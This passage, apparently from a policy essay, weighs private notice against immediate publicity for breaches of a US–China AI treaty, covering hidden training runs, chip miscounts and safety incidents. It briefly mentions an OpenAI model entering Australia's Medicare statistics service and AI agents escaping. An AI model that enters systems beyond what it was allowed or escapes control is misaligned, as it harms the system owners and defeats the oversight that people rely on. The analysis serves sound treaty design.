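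A hidden run can finish before even a short notice period ends. Suppose a run needs 100 days and a rival detects it on day 70. If the rival has to wait 60 days before naming the state, the run will have been over for a month. The state also learns from the notice what the rival has seen, so it can hide the rest. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring the state to halt the disputed run while it replies.

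Private notice also weakens the incentive to confess first. If a state can avoid public naming by stopping once it is caught, it loses less by staying silent. This is why the threshold for a hidden run rises from 32 to 43 per cent in the table. A treaty could limit private notice to a first breach, or set a smaller penalty for a state that confesses before any notice.

The accuser must also be willing to carry out its threat to name the violator publicly. A president who wants a trade agreement may keep extending the notice period. Automatic naming after a fixed date would prevent such delays, but the accuser would also need evidence it could release. Otherwise the dispute could resemble the one over Russia's missile, in which the United States accused Russia of a violation years before it named the weapon.

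After a safety incident, privately notifying the country responsible is useful mainly when that country does not know what its system has done. The victim has no reason to wait for a formal reply before protecting itself.

### The case for immediate publicity

The strongest argument for publicity is that countries other than the two rivals are also at risk. MIRI defends worldwide enforcement by arguing that one reckless project anywhere could endanger everyone. If that is correct, people in Japan or Brazil have as much at stake in a hidden training run as people in the United States or China.

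The argument does not depend on fears of human extinction. The Medicare statistics service that OpenAI's model entered belonged to Australia, which is not a party to the US–China channel. A confidential rule between the two rivals could in principle let Beijing hear of such an incident before Canberra did.

Allies and legislatures also have to support the treaty. An ally that has given up its own large training runs will want to know whether the leading countries are doing the same. Legislators who discover that their government hid a rival's breach may not trust any later assurance. Confidential briefings for allies and legislative committees would partly address these concerns, though the public would still have to trust the government's account. Such briefings helped when American officials reported to Congress on the private commission with Moscow.

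Public disclosure is easiest to defend for accounting errors. The correction reveals little, and independent researchers can check it against trade and energy figures. The main danger is that a hostile politician will present a miscount as cheating, which may make officials slower to correct the next one.

A public alert about a safety incident reaches every country at risk, including those with no hotline, but a detailed account of how AI agents escaped could help criminals copy the method before anyone has fixed the weakness. A government could announce the danger immediately and publish the technical details later, much as security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw before describing it publicly.

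Immediate publicity works worst for a hidden run. It spreads the capability leak to every country and company at once, and may encourage several of them to start their own runs. It would also affect the two main rivals unequally, because an American president would face questions from Congress and the press, while the Chinese government could censor the report at home. In the table, a state would confess only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 53 per cent, so most of the breaches that came to light would probably have been found by others.

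A treaty could apply a different rule to each kind of breach, but a state reporting its own breach would then try to classify it as the kind with the most favourable rule. A government might report that it had miscounted 5,000 chips when it had used them for a secret training run. Inspectors would have to examine how the chips had been used before anyone could decide which rule applied.
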